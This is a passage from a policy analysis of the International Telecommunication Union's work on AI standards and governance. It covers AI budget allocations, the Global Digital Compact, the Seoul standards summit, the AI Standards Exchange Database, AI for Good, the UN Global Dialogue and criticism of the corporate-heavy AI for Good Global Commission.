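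Technical standards are often useful to regulators, so if a ban on supporting governance covered everything that supports regulation, opponents could use it against ordinary security work. For example, SG17's work on agent identity could help a network operator block a malicious agent, but it could also help a regulator find out whom to fine. A limit like the one in Resolution 101 avoids this problem because it depends on whether the work concerns telecommunications and ICTs, not on who might use the result.

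The American approach may also have been poor tactics. Alexander and Farmer favour a limited ITU, but they warned that Washington would end up "out of the conversation" if it reflexively rejected certain phrases or concepts. They advised Washington to build coalitions, because one country cannot get its way alone. Australia co-sponsored the American draft on AI in 2024, and two years later it filed its own proposal on Resolution 214.

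### Money for AI work

In March 2026 the secretary-general told the Council that ITU's AI activities were growing and that resources had to keep pace. ITU's *Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation* (2026) proposed only 1 million Swiss francs for AI, out of 11.44 million left over from 2025. The 1 million equals about 0.6 per cent of ITU's planned spending for that year. The secretariat asked for larger amounts to cover staff departures (2.5 million) and to keep the headquarters running during construction work (1.5 million).

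It wanted the money for AI for Good, tasks from WTSA-24 and other AI mandates. One stated purpose was "technical dialogue on ethical and inclusive AI", which is close to what the United States later tried to prohibit. The money would add to an AI Fund that ITU had set up in 2025 after a Council decision.

The surplus was also temporary. ITU attributed it largely to one-off income and delayed spending, and proposed using it only for time-limited work. The regular budget for 2026–2027 included a cut of 6 million francs. By May the secretariat had made half of this cut by spending less on travel and outside contractors, according to ITU's *Report by the Chair of the Standing Committee on Administration and Management* (2026).

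Donors pay for some of the work directly. In 2025, for example, Japan funded workshops on AI technology and standards in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia, which trained 253 people from 16 member states. This funding helps ITU assist developing countries, as member states have instructed it to do, but some of the help therefore depends on what donors want to fund.

At its 2026 session, the Council distributed the savings, including money for "short-term staffing for AI for Good and other initiatives" (ITU, 2026). ITU's summary does not give a separate amount for AI. Any savings unspent at the end of 2029 will go to ITU's reserves.

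## The Global Digital Compact, AI for Good, and the AI standards summits and database

Largely the same governments that limit ITU's AI work at its conferences have called for AI standards through the UN in New York. In paragraph 58 of the Global Digital Compact, member states call on standards bodies to collaborate on "interoperable artificial intelligence standards that uphold safety, reliability, sustainability and human rights". ITU reproduces the paragraph in its list of the Compact's AI commitments. The request is to standards bodies in general, including ITU, ISO, IEC and the engineers' association IEEE. It includes no lead body, deadline or funding.

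ITU appears by name in paragraph 69 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, beside UNESCO and the UN's two development agencies, UNDP and UNCTAD. Member states invite them all to support the Compact "within their existing mandates", so it gives ITU no new authority over AI. They single ITU out on internet access, however, affirming its "important role" in connecting people and inviting it to continue. The whole Compact covers only non-military matters, which leaves out standards for AI weapons.

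The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, proposed a more detailed plan. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended an "AI standards exchange" bringing together standards bodies, technology companies, civil society and members of a future scientific panel. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards for measuring AI systems, debate and evaluate those standards, and identify where new ones were needed.

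ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* credits the idea of the exchange to paragraphs 58 to 60 of the Compact, but none of them contains it. Paragraph 59 is about languages and cultures, and paragraph 60 is about training and access to AI resources. The mistake makes the project's backing look slightly stronger, because all UN member states adopted the Compact, while the advisory body could only make recommendations.

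### The summits in New Delhi and Seoul

On 14 October 2024, three weeks after governments adopted the Compact, ITU, ISO and IEC announced an International AI Standards Summit for 2025. The three bodies, which work together as the World Standards Cooperation, made the announcement at a symposium in New Delhi just before WTSA-24 and presented it as a direct response to the UN's call, according to The Auditor's *2025 International AI Standards Summit* (2024). They also proposed a shared database of AI standards.

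ITU now counts the New Delhi event as the first summit and Seoul as the second, but Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) called Seoul the "inaugural" summit and said its audience was personally invited.

The Korean Agency for Technology and Standards hosted the Seoul summit on 2 and 3 December 2025. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) gave an expected attendance of more than 300 people from 65 countries, but ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reported about 270 from 49. The sessions covered risk management, cybersecurity, ways to check that products meet standards, and help for emerging economies.

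The main result was the Seoul Statement, in which the three organisations made four commitments:

- to take account of "socio-technical dimensions", meaning how an AI system affects people, organisations and the environment where it is in use;
- to deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other;
- to strengthen an inclusive community of governments, companies and other groups that develops and applies AI standards;
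- to work with companies and public bodies on AI training.

The Statement repeats the Compact's goal of an "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe, and secure digital future for all", but its commitments are softer than the Compact's request. Governments asked for standards that uphold human rights, while the organisations promised to consider those rights and better understand their connection to standards. The Statement has no timetable or measure of success. The three organisations issued it at nine in the morning on the summit's first day, so participants had no chance to negotiate it there.

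The first commitment could be awkward for ITU because Russia objected in 2024 to SG21 considering the ethics of AI. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, don't face quite the same problem. ITU's engineers can still consider how people will use a system when they write a test for it, but a proposal that seems to be about ethics could reopen the argument.

ITU (2025) described the summits as annual, but a third does not appear to have taken place in 2026, and there seems to be no public date for one.

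### The AI Standards Exchange Database

ITU launched the database on 11 July 2025, at that year's AI for Good summit. It began with over 700 standards and technical reports from ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). By March 2026 it had over 800 entries, and the *AI Standards Exchange Database* page now gives the total as more than 870. In July 2026, Onoe also listed the European telecoms standards body ETSI and South Korea's TTA as contributors.

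ITU runs the AI standards database, and other standards bodies apply to ITU to have their work included, although the Compact did not put ITU in charge of AI standards. ITU may also be the largest contributor, since its own AI standards and related publications would make up more than half of the database if all of them are in it. IEEE (2025) put its own contribution at over 100.

Each entry in the database includes details such as the title, the responsible committee, an abstract, the date and whether the document is in force or still a draft. ITU also classifies entries by industry, by application and by "human-AI activity", which means the human task that the AI system automates. A hospital buying diagnostic software could narrow the list to health care and see which organisations have published relevant documents.

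The hospital would not learn from the listing whether a standard is good, whether manufacturers follow it, or whether a particular product meets it. It could also find two standards on the same subject and not know which to choose. For the same reason, the total number of listings is a poor measure of progress, because a draft that experts later abandon counts as much as a standard that every phone uses. The total can also rise because another organisation has handed over its old documents.

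The database is only part of what the advisory body had in mind:

| | Advisory body's proposal | What ITU and its partners built |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Definitions and standards for measuring and evaluating AI | Standards and technical reports on AI in general, with drafts |
| Evaluation | Debate and evaluation of standards and how organisations make them | Panels and summits, but no evaluation of entries |
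| Gaps | A formal task of the exchange | Users can search for gaps themselves |
| Participants | Standards bodies, companies, civil society and the scientific panel | Mainly standards bodies |

The other two components of ITU's exchange are news and training courses. Evaluation is probably missing because standards bodies have little incentive to join a database that might publish negative assessments of their work. Leaving it out made the project easier to agree on but less useful to a regulator choosing between standards. Hersey (2025) reported in *UN adds to global AI governance push with centralized standards database* that the database's contributors called it only part of a solution for AI governance.

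The database also overlaps with SG13's roadmap of AI standards and JCA-AI's planned register. Linking it to the roadmap, which helps experts find gaps, would provide some of what the advisory body wanted.

### What AI for Good does for standards

ITU started AI for Good in 2017, and more than 50 UN partners now support it. It is best known for its annual summit in Geneva. The 2026 summit and the WSIS Forum, a UN meeting on digital development, together drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The 2025 events drew over 11,000 from 169 countries. AI for Good's year-round online network had more than 55,000 members by March 2026.

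For the standards work, AI for Good is mainly a place to recruit people and start projects. A doctor or an aid worker is unlikely to attend a study group meeting but might go to a session on AI in health. ITU then sets up longer-running "global initiatives" with agencies that know the subject. The World Health Organization and the UN's intellectual property agency are partners in the health initiative, and three UN food and agriculture agencies help lead the food systems initiative. ITU describes such initiatives as "pre-standardization" because they collect examples and requirements that engineers can use later.

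AI for Good also supports testing. Its "sandbox" gives researchers computing power, data and models to try out systems that follow ITU-T standards. GENIE.AI, an open-source project, lets developers test how governments might use generative AI in public services, and ITU wants the results to inform specifications.

None of these activities can approve a Recommendation, so even a proposal with wide support at the summit still has to go through a study group. ITU's publicity can obscure the study groups' role. At the close of the 2026 summit, for example, ITU credited AI for Good with announcing the focus group on AI agents, but SG17 had created the group in June.

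ITU, ISO, IEC and other standards organisations use the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration to coordinate work on detecting deepfakes and on provenance, the record of where an image or video came from and who changed it. In July 2025 the collaboration published a technical paper and a policy paper. Coordination is useful because a label that a camera attaches to a photo helps readers only if editing software preserves it and websites can read it. However, the collaboration cannot make the companies involved adopt the same format, and agreement on related standards is not assured. SG17's draft on digital watermarking failed to win approval a year after these papers appeared.

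### ITU's part in the UN's AI governance

ITU also helps run two bodies that grew out of the Compact, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly established both in 2025. The panel's 40 members assess evidence about AI, and governments and others meet at the Dialogue to discuss what to do about it. ITU shares the secretariat for both with UNESCO, the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) and the Secretary-General's executive office.

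ITU's secretariat role gave it some influence over who was heard. It helped select the panel from more than 2,600 candidates and worked with UNESCO to coordinate the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. But panel members serve in a personal capacity, and the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue, so ITU could not dictate the panel's findings or what governments said about them.

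Before the meeting, organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put training and other capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). ITU is better equipped to help with capacity-building than with safety, since it already runs courses and helps countries plan networks. The panel supported the concern about safety in its preliminary report, warning that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

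In its third, less visible role, ITU co-chairs the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI with UNESCO. The group, which coordinates AI work across more than 60 UN entities, has produced ethical principles for the UN's own use of AI and contributes to an online catalogue of over 800 UN projects. Such a catalogue can show, for example, that two agencies are building similar tools for farmers.

The Dialogue is weak because it cannot enforce anything. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, add that many of the harms under discussion were already well documented and that the United States stayed away. They want the UN to move on to mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits for AI companies and governments. That seems unlikely without the United States, where many of those companies are based. The Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027.

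Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommended that ODET take forward the Dialogue's plan to link existing governance initiatives. It saw benefits in holding future meetings alongside ITU's summit, where companies are already present, but only with independent safeguards against undue corporate influence.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

The worry about corporate influence had become more concrete that July, when ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is vice-chair. The member list in ITEdgeNews' *President Kagame, Salesforce CEO Benioff and ITU Secretary-General launch AI for Good* has 44 names. Twenty-seven come from companies or investment firms, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft,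 Anthropic and ZTE. Eight represent national governments, six represent intergovernmental bodies, and none come from universities.

During the summit week, more than 45 organisations and experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Committee to Protect Journalists, signed ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). They welcomed ITU's work on AI and praised the Dialogue for including civil society, but criticised the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" in the Commission. They asked for independent members from civil society and academia, a permanent way to contribute expertise, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the Dialogue and the scientific panel.

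Two members do come from non-profit organisations, which is why the word "meaningful" matters. One chairs the B Team, a group of business and civil society leaders, and the other is a priest who heads a foundation on technology and ethics. Neither can easily represent groups that work with people AI has harmed. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that local organisations are often the quickest to hear from those people.

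ITU's case for the Commission is that it should produce practical results. According to the *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview*, the Commission is meant to find ways to "strengthen trust, support responsible innovation, and enhance human capability", and to complement the Dialogue and the panel. Inviting people who control money and technology makes sense if the aim is to build data centres or bring AI tools to clinics. In *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026), Axios thought the Commission might have the most success in widening access for people who are still offline, and doubted it could agree on other concrete goals.

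The defence is weaker for another of the Commission's tasks, which is to examine, under the heading of trust, "the appropriate level and sources of intervention" needed for responsible AI. This presumably includes regulation, and companies that such intervention would affect hold a clear majority of the seats. The Commission has no power to make rules or standards and meets only once a year, so its influence will come from its calls to action and the prominence of its members.

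ITU does not appear to have replied to the letter publicly, but it has changed the *About the Commission* page on its website. An earlier version listed civil society among the groups that the Commission brings together. A later version omits civil society and adds that new commissioners will join and broaden the range of "stakeholder perspectives". ITU may be planning to appoint the missing members, but it has not promised to.

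### Can standards advance where treaties cannot?

At the July summit, Bilel Jamoussi, the deputy director of ITU-T's secretariat, argued that standards are the most practical way to begin international cooperation on AI governance. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, said that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Both men work for an organisation that makes standards, but their argument has some merit. Since the start of 2025, ITU has approved standards for testing AI models and agents, while governments remain far from agreeing on a worldwide treaty with binding rules for the most powerful systems.

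Standards are easier to agree on than treaties, largely because they require less. A government can let a Recommendation pass without changing any law. Companies also have commercial reasons to take part. Philippe Metzger, the head of IEC, told Stokel-Walker that standards bring credibility, access to markets and easier financing. A treaty offers companies less and may oblige governments to restrict them.

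Governments can still sign agreements on AI when they don't wait for every country to join. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Its representative told the Seoul summit that the convention provides "a legal and ethical foundation upon which these standards may rest", according to the Council of Europe's *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reported another agreement in July 2026. It probably concerns WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China has promoted, though an agreement to found an organisation need not contain any rules for AI.

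Standards bodies also struggle to reach consensus. Metzger said this has become much harder in a more fragmented world, and ITU's study groups could not agree on which of them should lead on "trust".

Chatham House proposes a modest goal for 2027, based on a suggestion from Costa Rica at the Dialogue: shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. Countries could agree on these even while the United States and China compete. Small developers could also avoid paying for the same tests twice. But using a common form to report AI accidents would be voluntary unless a regulator or buyer required it.

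National laws and contracts can create such requirements without a global treaty, so standards are useful even before one exists. They help much less when governments disagree about the goal itself. If the major powers wanted to limit the training of very capable models, engineers could write a standard for measuring those capabilities, and inspectors could use it to check each side's compliance. The governments would still have to agree on the limit and let the inspectors in.
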